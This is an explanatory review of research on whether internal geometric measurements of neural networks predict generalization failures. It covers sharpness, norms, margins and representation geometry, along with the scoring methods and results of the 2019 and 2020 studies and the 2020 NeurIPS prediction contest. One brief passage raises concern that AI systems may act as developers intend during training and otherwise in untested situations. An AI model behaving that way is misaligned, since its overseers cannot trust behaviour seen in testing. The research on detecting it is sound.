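# Can Internal Geometric Measurements Predict Generalization Failures Before Deployment?

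## What is measured, and what it is meant to predict

Generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to do well on data it was not trained on. Developers usually check it by holding back part of their data and counting the finished model's errors on that part. This works well as long as the inputs the model later receives resemble the held-out data. Often they do not, and then a model with an excellent test score can fail in use. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in geometric measurements of the trained network itself. These are lengths, distances, slopes and dimensions that anyone with access to the network's weights can compute before deployment. Researchers still dispute what, if anything, these measurements predict.

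### What there is to measure

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes receives each photograph as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer outputs ten scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

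If the network has *d* weights, any setting of them is a list of *d* numbers, or a point in *d*-dimensional space. Each point has a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the training labels badly. Treating the loss as height gives a landscape over weight space, called the loss surface. Training starts at a random point and takes small steps downhill. The developer chooses the hyperparameters beforehand, including the size of the steps (the learning rate), the number of examples used in each step (the batch size) and the number of layers in the network (its depth). The random seed determines the starting point and the order of the examples.

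The loss landscape has many low points. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that different weights can give the same loss and still differ in other respects. This causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

Each layer between the pixels and the ten scores turns the photograph into a vector of activations, called its representation at that layer. Researchers study the next-to-last layer most, because the final scores are a linear function of its activations. Each photograph is a point in that layer's space, with the cats forming one cloud of points and the trucks another. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) computes the dimension and spread of these clouds.

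The decision boundary is the set of points where the network's answer changes from one class to another. For a two-class linear classifier with weight vector *w*, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the set of inputs *x* for which ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ = 0, which is a flat surface through the origin. An example's margin is its distance from this surface. In a deep network, the boundary between two classes is flat in the next-to-last layer and usually curved in the space of input photographs.

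The linear case also shows why it matters which of these objects one measures. Multiplying *w* by ten moves the point in weight space a long way and makes the vector ten times as long, but it leaves the boundary and every answer unchanged. A warning based on the length of *w* would therefore be a false alarm.

| Object | Family of measurement | Typical quantity |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Norms and spectra | The most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector |
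| The loss surface around the trained weights | Sharpness | The rise in training loss after a small change to the weights |
| The loss surface around the trained weights | Local learning coefficient | How fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss shrinks |
| The decision boundary | Margins | The distance from data points to the nearest boundary |
| The representations | Dimension and spread | The number of directions in which a class's cloud varies in ways that matter for classification |

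Benchmarks often mix geometric measures with non-geometric ones. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), for instance, groups its candidate measures by the source of their signal. It includes measures based on the network's outputs and on the optimization process alongside norms, margins and sharpness.

### The generalization gap

The oldest target for all these measurements is the generalization gap. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, the proposal for a contest in predicting it, define the gap of a network *f* as

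$$g(f) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{val}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{val}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y] \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{train}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]$$

Here *x* is an input and *y* its correct label, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each half of the formula is therefore an error rate, first on held-out data and then on the training data. Suppose a network gets 500 of its 50,000 training photographs wrong, which is 1%, and 900 of 10,000 held-out photographs, which is 9%. Its gap is 8 percentage points. (The held-out figure is itself an estimate of the true probability of error. With 10,000 photographs its standard error is about 0.3 points.)

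A network can have a small gap between its training error and its held-out error and still perform poorly. One with 10% training error and 12% held-out error has a gap of only 2 points. Jiang and colleagues mostly avoid this confusion by training their networks until they make almost no errors on the training data, so the gap nearly equals the held-out error. Two networks with the same architecture and perfect training scores could still differ by up to 20 points in test accuracy, depending on the optimizer, the learning rate and the batch size.

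### Four things people call a generalization failure

People use "generalization failure" to mean more than one thing, including a large gap between training and test performance on in-distribution data, which is data from the same source as the training set.

A network can also lose accuracy under a same-label shift, where the inputs change but the classes stay the same. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects 29 datasets with such shifts. Some contain photographs with artificial noise or blur. Others contain sketches, pictures from wildlife cameras in new locations, or tissue slides from other hospitals. A few isolate a subgroup that is underrepresented in the training data, such as blond men in a set of face images where most blond people are women. Networks trained on that set tend to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence.

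Under a new-class shift, developers reuse a network's representations for classes it was never trained on. The network has no output for those classes, so developers freeze it and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its representations. Failure means the representations are too poor for the probe to classify well. Chou and colleagues give several examples among public models. One is the image network RegNetY-1.6GF, for which the software library PyTorch offers two sets of weights. The newer weights score higher on ImageNet, the photograph collection both sets were trained on (80.9% against 78.0%), but a linear probe for types of aircraft reaches 25.9% with them and 42.8% with the older ones.

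Another failure is unwanted behaviour in situations that nobody tested. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this in AI systems trained to act on human intentions. Such a system may do what its developers want throughout training and something else in unfamiliar circumstances. No dataset of those circumstances exists, and there is often no agreed right answer.

Evidence that a measurement predicts one of these failures is not evidence that it predicts another, so each pairing of a measurement with a failure needs its own test. Chou and colleagues studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the dimension of the class clouds predicted how well a linear probe would do on new classes. That relation did not hold for noisy and blurred versions of the original photographs, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a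 dependable one. A different geometric measurement might do better on corrupted images. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) links neighbouring representations of the same class into graphs, and reports that two properties of those graphs, computed from in-distribution data alone, track accuracy on such images.

### Equal test scores, different networks

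Held-out accuracy does not separate the networks that will fail from those that will not, which is a reason to look inside them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed this on a large scale in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many distinct models with equally strong test performance. They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed and keeping the data, architecture and hyperparameters fixed. They then compared the copies on the ordinary test set and on "stress tests" whose inputs differ from the training data in some known way.

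In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, were trained on ImageNet. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so a developer would have treated them as interchangeable. On pixelated photographs, one of the stress tests, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, according to the study's 2020 preprint. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted its accuracy on the stress tests.

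Underspecification here is the spread among the copies, which the ordinary test did not reveal. The drop from 75.9% to 19.7% is a separate effect that occurred in every copy and comes from the mismatch between clean and pixelated photographs. D'Amour and colleagues also found such hidden differences in medical imaging, genomics, clinical risk prediction and the language model BERT, where the strength of gender bias varied with the seed.

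Networks with nearly equal validation scores can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a properly nested order, like `(())`, or had unequal numbers, which rules out proper nesting, like `(()`. A network could therefore classify them all correctly by counting or by checking the order. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on validation data. When tested on strings like `)(`, where the count is right but the order is wrong, some networks accepted nearly all of them and others rejected most. A third, smaller group went by the first symbol alone. Those networks cannot have used that rule on familiar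 strings, because it would have misjudged half of the ones they had to reject. The seed and the hyperparameters both influenced which rule a network ended up with, and patterns inside the networks, observed only on familiar strings, helped to predict it.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that differences in generalization come from differences in internal algorithms and representations, so anyone who cares about behaviour in new contexts has to study those. Two networks of the same architecture that give different answers to the same photograph must differ somewhere in their weights, so the premise is hard to deny. But this does not guarantee that a single number captures the difference, or that anyone can find it with reasonable effort. They also discuss the objection that a structural understanding may be unattainable.

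For Chou and colleagues, a measurement that reliably precedes failure in networks would be useful even without a known mechanism. They take medical biomarkers as their example. Doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before anyone had mapped the lipid pathways. The weakness of this approach is that a correlation without a mechanism gives little guidance on when it will stop holding, such as in a new architecture.

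Underspecification can also be addressed without access to a model's weights. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical applications, found that equally accurate models contradicted each other on individual cases. It recommends combining several models and abstaining on some cases.

### What data the forecaster has

In the most restrictive condition, the forecaster has only the trained network and its training data. Jiang and colleagues used this condition in their contest, where entrants submitted code that took a network and its training set and returned a single number. A measurement that worked under this condition would be valuable where data are scarce, because developers could train on all of it instead of holding some out.

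A user who has labelled held-out data from the same source can count the errors instead of forecasting the generalization gap. Dziugaite and colleagues, who are interested in theory, grant that held-out error gives a precise estimate of the true error rate, but object that it explains nothing. For practical purposes, a geometric measurement is then useful only if it predicts something else, such as accuracy after a distribution shift, better than the held-out score does.

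A forecaster may also have unlabelled data from the place of use. For example, a hospital considering a network for reading tissue slides can supply its own slides long before a pathologist labels them. Yu and colleagues tested ten methods that use such data on 1,444 trained networks. Most of the methods rely on the network's outputs, such as its confidence, and they work well on artificial corruptions but much less well on natural shifts. A forecaster has no such data when predicting failures in situations that nobody foresaw.

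### Ranking networks and estimating one network's error

Most studies in this field ask a measurement to put networks in order. In the contest of Jiang and colleagues, a perfect measure μ satisfies

$$\operatorname{sgn}\big(\mu(w)-\mu(w')\big)=\operatorname{sgn}\big(g(w)-g(w')\big)$$

for every pair of networks *w* and *w′*, which means that whichever has the larger gap also has the larger μ. Suppose three networks have gaps of 2, 5 and 9 points and the measure comes out at 140, 300 and 310. The ranking is perfect, and a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau would give it full marks. But somebody with only the third network, and the number 310, has no idea whether its gap is 9 points or 40.

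Estimating the error of one network is harder, and fewer methods attempt it. Yu and colleagues note that only a few methods in their field predict accuracy, while most compute a score that is supposed to rise and fall with it. Learning theory provides upper bounds on the error rate, but Dziugaite and colleagues stress that for networks of practical size these are usually vacuous, such as a guarantee that the error will not exceed 100%, which is true of every classifier. Jiang and colleagues argue that even a vacuous bound can be informative if it ranks networks correctly.

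A ranking is enough for a developer who has fifty trained networks and will use one of them regardless. A hospital offered only one network must decide whether to use it at all, so it needs an estimate of the error, or at least a threshold calibrated on similar networks. For the fifty copies of ResNet-50, a measurement that ranked them perfectly on pixelated photographs would have identified the best copies, but a copy two standard deviations above the average would still have got three photographs in four wrong.

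## How a measurement is tested: two large studies of trained networks

A measurement can rank two or three networks correctly by luck. To test whether it is reliable, researchers train many networks with different hyperparameters, compute the measurement on each, and compare the resulting ranking with the ranking by generalization gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) published the first large study of this kind, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. A year later, Dziugaite and colleagues ran a similar study with a stricter score and got much less encouraging results.

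Both studies concern in-distribution error, so neither shows how a measure would do on blurred photographs or on new classes.

The two groups disagree mostly about how to keep score, and the scores take some explaining.

### Counting pairs

This example uses six imaginary networks that differ only in depth and learning rate. The gaps are in percentage points, and the measure is a number that should be larger when the gap is larger.

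| Network | Depth | Learning rate | Gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | low | 20 | 50 |
| B | 2 | high | 17 | 55 |
| C | 4 | low | 14 | 30 |
| D | 4 | high | 12 | 34 |
| E | 8 | low | 9 | 10 |
| F | 8 | high | 7 | 13 |

Six networks form 15 pairs. Network A has a larger gap and a larger measure than C, so this pair counts as +1. A has a larger gap than B but a smaller measure, so that pair counts as −1. Kendall's tau (τ) is the average of these values over all the pairs. The 12 pairs of unequal depth are in the right order and the 3 pairs of equal depth are in the wrong order, so τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

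If there are no ties and the measure orders a share *p* of the pairs correctly, then τ = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so *p* = (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0.6 means 80% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.66 means 83%. A tau of 0.3 means 65%, only 15 points above the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

### One hyperparameter at a time

In the example, the respectable tau of 0.6 comes entirely from depth. The measure puts every pair of networks of equal depth in the wrong order. Ranking the networks by depth alone would give a tau of 0.8, counting ties as zero.

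Jiang and colleagues therefore also compute tau within small groups of networks that are identical except for one hyperparameter, and call the result the granulated Kendall's coefficient. Networks A, C and E differ only in depth, and so do B, D and F. Tau is 1 in both groups, so ψ, the score for depth, is 1. A and B differ only in learning rate, as do C and D, and E and F. Tau is −1 in all three groups, so ψ for learning rate is −1. Ψ, the average of ψ over the hyperparameters, is 0.

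The difference is also large in real data. Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that captures depth perfectly but ranks networks of the same depth at random. On their networks, it would reach a tau of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

### What a measure adds to the hyperparameters

A measure can have a high Ψ without affecting generalization. For example, raising the learning rate might independently shrink both the generalization gap and the measure. Jiang and colleagues used a score from information theory to get closer to identifying cause and effect.

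Draw two networks at random and ask which has the larger gap. With nothing else to go on this is a coin toss, or one bit of uncertainty. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the order of the measure reduces that uncertainty. Suppose that the measure and the gap agree on 80% of pairs, as in the example, and that either network is equally likely to come first. Then the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

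| | Measure larger in first network | Measure larger in second network |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap larger in first network** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Gap larger in second network** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the measure had nothing to do with the gap, all four cells would be 0.25. Mutual information compares the actual cells with that value:

$$2\times 0.4\,\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25}\;+\;2\times 0.1\,\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25}\;\approx\;0.54-0.26\;=\;0.28$$

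The maximum is one bit, so the measure supplies about 0.28 of it. If the measure and the gap instead *disagreed* on 80% of pairs, the 0.4s and the 0.1s would change places and the sum would still be 0.28, so the score doesn't distinguish agreement from disagreement. This is defensible, since anyone who knows that a measure is reliably backward can reverse it, but they would have to learn that from somewhere else. Weak agreement also scores close to zero, with 60% agreement giving only 0.03.

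Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for somebody who already knows some of the hyperparameters. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, explains it as a matter of grouping. One puts together the networks that share, say, a depth and a batch size, computes the mutual information within each group, and averages over the groups. Dividing by the uncertainty about the gap that remains within the groups gives a number from 0 to 1. The final score is the lowest such number over every choice *S* of at most two known hyperparameters:

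$$\mathcal{K}(\mu)=\min_{|S|\le 2}\;\frac{I(V_\mu;V_g\mid U_S)}{H(V_g\mid U_S)}$$

Here *V*<sub>μ</sub> is the sign of the difference in the measure between two networks, *V*<sub>g</sub> is the sign of the difference in their gaps, and *U*<sub>S</sub> stands for the values of the known hyperparameters. *I* is the mutual information and *H* is the remaining uncertainty.

A measure that merely records depth scores 0, because it is constant within any group of equally deep networks. The measure in the six-network example does much better, and not for a good reason. For someone who knows the depth, it always gives the wrong order, and a perfectly wrong order earns the full score of 1. (The 2020 contest adopted this score, multiplied by 100.)

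### The 2019 study

Jiang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, a standard type for images, to classify CIFAR-10. They varied seven hyperparameters, giving each three values: batch size, learning rate, depth, width (channels per layer), optimizer, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout rate (the share of activations that training switches off at random). The combinations make 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Five repetitions and a further round on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, brought the total to over 10,000. The main results come from the 2,187, for which the researchers computed more than 40 measures.

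The researchers tried to keep differences in training loss from explaining the results. They trained each network until its loss on the training data fell to 0.01. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data better than others, and training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap. They also did not use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the photographs. Augmented networks generalize better but often cannot reach the target loss, so any measure that reflects the leftover training error would seem to predict generalization simply by detecting which networks used augmentation.

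As a yardstick they scored an "oracle", which is the true gap plus random noise. The table gives typical members of each family.

| Family, and what it looks at | Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: how many adjustable numbers the network has | Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Outputs: how clearly the network's scores favour the right answers | Final training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 |
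| Norms: how large the weights are, or how far they moved in training | Spectral bound, from the most that each layer can stretch a vector | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| | Distance of the weights from their starting point | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| | Path norm, which adds up products of weights along all routes through the network | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness and PAC-Bayes: how large a change to the weights the network tolerates | PAC-Bayes bound, from random changes | 0.293 | 0.360 |
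| | Sharpness, from worst-case changes in proportion to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Optimization: how training went | Steps taken to bring the training loss down to 0.1 | −0.264 | −0.279 |
| | Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Yardstick | Oracle with noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| | Oracle with noise of 5 percentage points | 0.438 | 0.256 |

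The best measure was a version of sharpness: the inverse of the largest proportional change to the weights, in the most damaging direction, that keeps training error at or below 10%. Its tau was 0.484, which means it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. It did slightly better than the oracle with 2 points of noise on comparisons that vary one hyperparameter, but far worse over all pairs. It did about as well on SVHN, with a tau of 0.568 and a Ψ of 0.517.

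Even this measure was uneven, scoring 0.762 for changes in learning rate but only 0.148 for changes in dropout. Jiang and colleagues also scored the old rule of thumb that more dropout gives a smaller gap. That rule requires no measurement, and it scored 0.969 for changes in dropout.

The most surprising failures were among the norms. In theory, a smaller spectral bound should go with a smaller gap, but the opposite happened for all seven hyperparameters. Dropout partly explains this, because it usually reduces the gap, yet the networks with more dropout had larger norms. Networks with more weights also tended to have smaller gaps, which agrees with the common observation that oversized networks generalize well.

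One variant of the spectral bound, which takes the starting weights into account, had a tau of −0.576, so it put 79% of pairs in the wrong order. Yet it had the highest conditional mutual information of any real measure in the full results, 0.056, just ahead of the winning sharpness measure at 0.054. A reader who saw only those scores would think the bound had succeeded. Much of its information concerns depth. Its mutual information with the gap is 0.254 when no hyperparameter is known and 0.118 when depth is known.

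Both of those top scores are also low in absolute terms. The oracle scores 0.050 with 5 points of noise and 0.164 with 2 points. If a measure adds no more information to two known hyperparameters than an estimate of the gap with a typical error of 5 points, it is of limited use for comparing networks whose gaps differ by less than 5 points.

Jiang and colleagues call their analysis a small step towards establishing causes. They note that it covers only two datasets and seven hyperparameters, and that its convolutional classifiers are smaller than those used in production.

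### The 2020 study

Dziugaite and colleagues accepted the idea of a large experiment but objected to the averaging. Because Ψ is an average over groups of networks, a measure can score well even if it is wrong every time under some particular change.

Their unit of analysis is an "environment", meaning two hyperparameter settings that differ in one respect, such as depth 2 against depth 3 with all else equal. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting, so each environment offers 100 pairings. The sign-error of a measure in an environment is the share of those pairings that it puts in the wrong order. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment:

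$$\text{robust sign-error}(\mu)=\max_{e}\;\Pr\nolimits_{e}\big[\mu \text{ orders the pair wrongly}\big]$$

The six networks from earlier make nine environments, each with one pair of networks. The sign-error is 0 in the six environments that change the depth and 1 in the three that change the learning rate. The average is therefore one third, and the robust sign-error is 1.

The real experiment used 1,000 hyperparameter settings: every combination of five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each setting was run with ten seeds, for a total of 10,000 training runs, and the 300 runs that failed to fit the training data were excluded. The analysis covers 24 measures, most adapted from the 2019 list, and over 1.6 million pairs of runs.

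Dziugaite and colleagues also accounted for noise in the measured gaps, which the earlier study had not done. Two networks with gaps of 8.0 and 8.1 points might well change places on a different test set, so ranking them wrongly should not count against a measure. The researchers therefore discarded pairs whose difference could easily be noise. With their 10,000 test photographs, this rule removed differences below about 2 points. They then dropped any environment with too few pairs left.

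All 24 measures had the worst possible robust sign-error, meaning that each one predicted the wrong direction for every usable pair of seeds in at least one environment.

The results for individual hyperparameters are more informative than this headline.

Most measures correctly predicted that a larger training set would shrink the generalization gap. The study's formulas divide by the number of training examples, but this doesn't guarantee the right prediction, because the rest of a formula can grow faster than the number of examples. Some measures built from products of the layers' norms rose with more data, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.

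For width, only 328 of the 4,000 environments passed the noise filter, because the networks were all so large that making them wider hardly changed the generalization gap. Across those 328, every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1. A wider range of widths might have produced larger changes in the gap for the measures to predict.

When the networks differed in depth, many measures failed in most environments. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better in some. One worked well for the change from depth 3 to depth 4 but failed completely for the change from 4 to 5. Nearly all of its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the study's smaller networks overfitted badly.

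For learning rate, norm-based measures beat the others. But in the 2019 tables, a sharpness measure has the best score for learning rate, and scores for the norm-based measures range from strongly negative to strongly positive.

The two studies also had different results for depth. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, even on average. Jiang and colleagues had found several with a ψ above 0.8. Dropout may explain the difference, since most of the networks in the earlier study used it and none in the later study did. If so, how well a measure predicts the effect of depth depends on whether the networks use dropout, and a measure that works on one kind of network may not work as well on a new kind. In both studies, the path norm and a PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did fairly well on average, and products of spectral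 norms did poorly.

Dziugaite and colleagues also tried to predict the size of the gap. For each measure, they fitted the straight line that predicted the gap with the smallest worst-case error across all the settings. Many measures did better than a constant guess. However, they fitted and judged each line on the same networks, so the results show the best a line could do on those networks, and the measures may predict the gap less well on others.

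### Average or worst case

The researchers judged measures by their worst case because they wanted a theory of why networks generalize. A theory that gives the wrong answer whenever the depth goes from 4 to 5 is missing something, however well it does elsewhere. Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine, a classic linear classifier, to illustrate how a measure can work for the wrong reason. Its training rule picks the shortest weight vector that keeps every training example at or above a prescribed score. That vector is short when the classes are far apart and long when they are close together, so its length can track the error rate quite well. But the length works as a measure only if the vector is left as training produced it, because rescaling it afterward would break the connection without changing any of the classifier's answers.

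Some of the conference's reviewers, whose comments are public, were not persuaded by Dziugaite and colleagues. After the authors responded, one reviewer still complained that they had justified the worst-case criterion only "poetically". Another pointed out that the result depends on how finely the researchers sample the settings, and that the results for width would probably look quite different if the study had included only two widths. This objection is serious because adding environments can raise a maximum but never lower it, so a study with enough of them is likely to find a complete failure for any imperfect measure. A robust sign-error of 1 establishes that a failure exists, but that failure could be one case in ten thousand or one in three.

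Robust sign-error is a worst-case score, so it can rate a measure that is usually right the same as one that is always wrong. In the study's results for SVHN alone, every measure still had a robust sign-error of 1, but many now had a low sign-error in at least 90% of environments. The path norm was right in every environment where only the depth changed.

A third reviewer thought that the 2019 study already had a worst-case test, because conditional mutual information takes a minimum over sets of known hyperparameters. Dziugaite and colleagues reply in an appendix that the minimum is over the choice of which hyperparameters are known, and the score still averages over their values. A measure that fails at depth 5 but works at depths 2, 3 and 4 can therefore still score well. They add that knowing two hyperparameters may not be enough to remove a coincidence that involves three, and that when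 all of them are known, the score drops to zero for every measure. The reviewer did not see the zero score as a problem, because if one knows everything about two networks except their random seeds, there should be little left to predict. That is reasonable for the networks in these two studies, but less so under distribution shift, where networks that differ only in their seeds can behave quite differently.

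The average score estimates how often a measure will be right on comparisons like those in the study, so a developer who trains many networks of one familiar kind can reasonably use it to pick good ones. The worst-case score shows whether the measure is useless for any of the changes tested in the study. This matters more to someone about to rely on a measure for an unfamiliar architecture, because the average comes from a population of networks that the new one doesn't belong to. The breakdown by hyperparameter is even more useful to that person, since it shows where the measure fails.

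Both scores use only the order of the networks, so they would not detect a measure that jumped a thousandfold after a harmless change in training, as long as the order came out right. Zhang and Louis (2025) report in *Position* that many measures are fragile in this way. The scores also don't show how much worse a wrongly chosen network is, because confusing the best network with the second best counts the same as confusing it with the worst.

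*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* adds a score, called normalized regret, for how far the network a measure ranks best falls short of the best one available. The score is the difference between the chosen network's gap and the smallest gap available, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest gaps, so 0 is the best possible choice and 1 is the worst. The benchmark also uses corrupted and perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs, and its gap is the difference between training accuracy and accuracy on these altered images. Some measures that predicted the ordinary gap weakly, or even in the wrong direction, were positively correlated with this new one, so a ranking of measures from the in-distribution studies does not carry over. Averages hid local failures here as well. For one type of network, many measures were close to chance or worse when the learning rate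 varied, but much more reliable when the weight decay varied.

Across 26 sets of networks, choosing a network by the best sharpness measure gave an average regret of 0.13, compared with 0.18 for ordinary validation accuracy and 0.39 for a random choice. The uncertainty ranges for sharpness and validation accuracy overlap considerably. As before, a network with a small gap may still have low accuracy on the altered images.

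## The Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning competition

Studies like these take a lot of computation, because anyone with an idea for a new measure has to train hundreds of networks before testing it. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues did that part for others by training 550 image classifiers for a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The contest, called Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, had no prize money, and entrants only had to write the code that computed their measure.

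Unlike the two earlier studies, the contest required entrants to choose a measure before seeing the networks used for the ranking. It therefore tested whether a measure that works on familiar networks also works on unfamiliar ones.

### The eight tasks

The networks form eight sets, which the organizers call tasks. The networks in a task share a training set and a general architecture but differ in hyperparameters such as depth, batch size, dropout and weight decay. Mouton lists the number of networks in each task and the range of their test accuracy.

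| Task | Phase | Architecture | Training images | Networks | Test accuracy, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public | VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 96 | 66.8–86.3% |
| 2 | Public | Network in Network | SVHN | 54 | 70.3–95.1% |
| 4 | Leaderboard | Fully convolutional, with batch normalization | CINIC-10 | 96 | 53.9–67.9% |
| 5 | Leaderboard | Fully convolutional, without it | CINIC-10 | 64 | 25.3–66.7% |
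| 6 | Hidden | Network in Network | Oxford Flowers | 96 | 58.4–73.9% |
| 7 | Hidden | Network in Network | Oxford Pets | 48 | 44.8–51.8% |
| 8 | Hidden | VGG-like | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 64 | 90.4–93.6% |
| 9 | Hidden | Network in Network | CIFAR-10, with altered copies | 32 | 84.4–93.1% |

The organizers never released a Task 3. All these networks are convolutional. The VGG-like ones end in fully connected layers, whereas a Network in Network averages each channel of its final layer over the whole image and so needs fewer weights. Batch normalization rescales a layer's activations using the average and spread of the current batch. Every network classifies at least 99% of its training images correctly, so its test accuracy nearly determines its generalization gap.

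Entrants could download Tasks 1 and 2, including the test results. For Tasks 4 and 5, they could submit code and see its score on a leaderboard. The ranking depended on the hidden tasks, and entrants learned their scores on those only after the contest had closed. The organizers had planned to allow each team one final submission, but one organizer, ydjiang (2020), announced in the forum notice *Details of the final phase and change of date* that each team would get three, all of which would count.

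The hidden tasks were harder in ways that entrants could not have known. Oxford Flowers has 102 classes and only 20 training images per class, while every earlier task had ten classes. The third-placed team, which built graphs from the networks' representations, had to use fewer graphs because of the extra classes, according to its report, *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (2020). In three of the four hidden tasks, the organizers also trained the networks on altered copies of the images, which they had not done in the earlier tasks.

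Task 8 is a weak test for a different reason. Its best and worst networks are only 3.2 points apart. Fashion-MNIST has 10,000 test images, and for a test set of that size, the noise filter of Dziugaite and colleagues removed differences below about 2 points. That filter would discard roughly half of the pairs of networks in Task 8, or more.

An entry's final score was its conditional mutual information, averaged over the hidden tasks.

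### The winning measure

The winners multiplied a measure of how well the classes separate inside the network by an error rate on artificial images. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) explains both measures.

The first number is the Davies-Bouldin index, an old measure of how good a clustering is. Feed training images to the network and record their representations at some hidden layer. For each class *i*, find the centre of its cloud of points and the typical distance *S*<sub>i</sub> of the points from that centre. For each pair of classes, find the distance *M*<sub>ij</sub> between the two centres. With *k* classes, the index is

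$$\text{DB}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{S_i+S_j}{M_{ij}}$$

If the cats lie about 2 units from their centre, the trucks lie about 3 units from theirs, and the centres are 10 units apart, the ratio for that pair is (2 + 3)/10 = 0.5. Moving the centres to 20 units apart halves it. A low index therefore means tight, well-separated clouds. Multiplying every activation by ten changes nothing, since the tens cancel, and this makes it possible to compare networks whose activations differ in scale. (Natekar and Sharma in fact averaged over the other classes instead of taking the worst one, because that scored better on most tasks.)

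The result depends heavily on the choice of layer. On Task 1, the index alone scored 1.76 at the first layer and 25.22 at the third layer from the end. On Task 2, the scores were 7.98 and 22.19. Natekar and Sharma nevertheless used the first layer for their general-purpose version, because the type of layer at a given position from the end can differ between networks. The first layer is an odd place to look for clusters of classes such as cats and trucks, since, as they note, first layers mostly detect edges and simple shapes.

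The second number is how often the network misclassifies a blend of two training images from the same class, measured over many pairs. Each blend is a pixel-by-pixel average, so two cats become a double exposure that still counts as a cat. The idea comes from mixup, a training method that blends images of different classes along with their labels. Natekar and Sharma used only same-class pairs because a network that never saw blends in training will probably do badly on blends of different classes, however well it generalizes. They preferred blending to flips or colour changes because it doesn't require knowing which changes are harmless for a given dataset, and because it moves an image towards another training image instead of towards something unlike the training data.

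Mouton describes the final measure as the index times the *accuracy* on blended images, but the formula in Natekar and Sharma's report counts errors. Errors make more sense, because loose clustering and failure on blended images should both accompany a large generalization gap, and with errors both raise the product.

The product averaged 22.92 out of 100 on the hidden tasks. If it were equally accurate in every group of networks, that score would mean it ordered about 77% of pairs correctly. Its scores ranged from 9.24 on the clothing pictures to 43.99 on Oxford Flowers, with 12.59 on Oxford Pets and 25.86 on CIFAR-10. The winning product scored 0.00 on Task 1, which also used CIFAR-10 but with a VGG-like architecture.

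The clustering index, the geometric half of the product, seems to have contributed less to its success than the blending accuracy did. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, 2021) scored the blending accuracy alone on all eight tasks. Those scores average 16.8 over the four hidden tasks, so adding the clustering index gained about 6 points.

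### The runner-up and the fall in scores

The second-place team, Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), tested whether altering an image changes a network's prediction. In *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, they flipped, cropped or brightened training images, raised their colour saturation, erased a patch, or reduced them to an outline of their edges. If the network still predicted the same class, the penalty was the change in its confidence. If it predicted a different class, the penalty was a fixed number that depended on the alteration. The measure was the sum of these penalties.

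Aithal and colleagues reasoned that convolutional networks rely too much on texture, so a network should easily handle an alteration that preserves texture, such as a flip. They therefore penalized a failure on a flipped image more than a failure on an edge map. In their best submission, the penalty was 6 for a flip, 3 for an edge map, 1 for a change in brightness, and 12 for a flip combined with extra saturation. They chose these weights by experiment.

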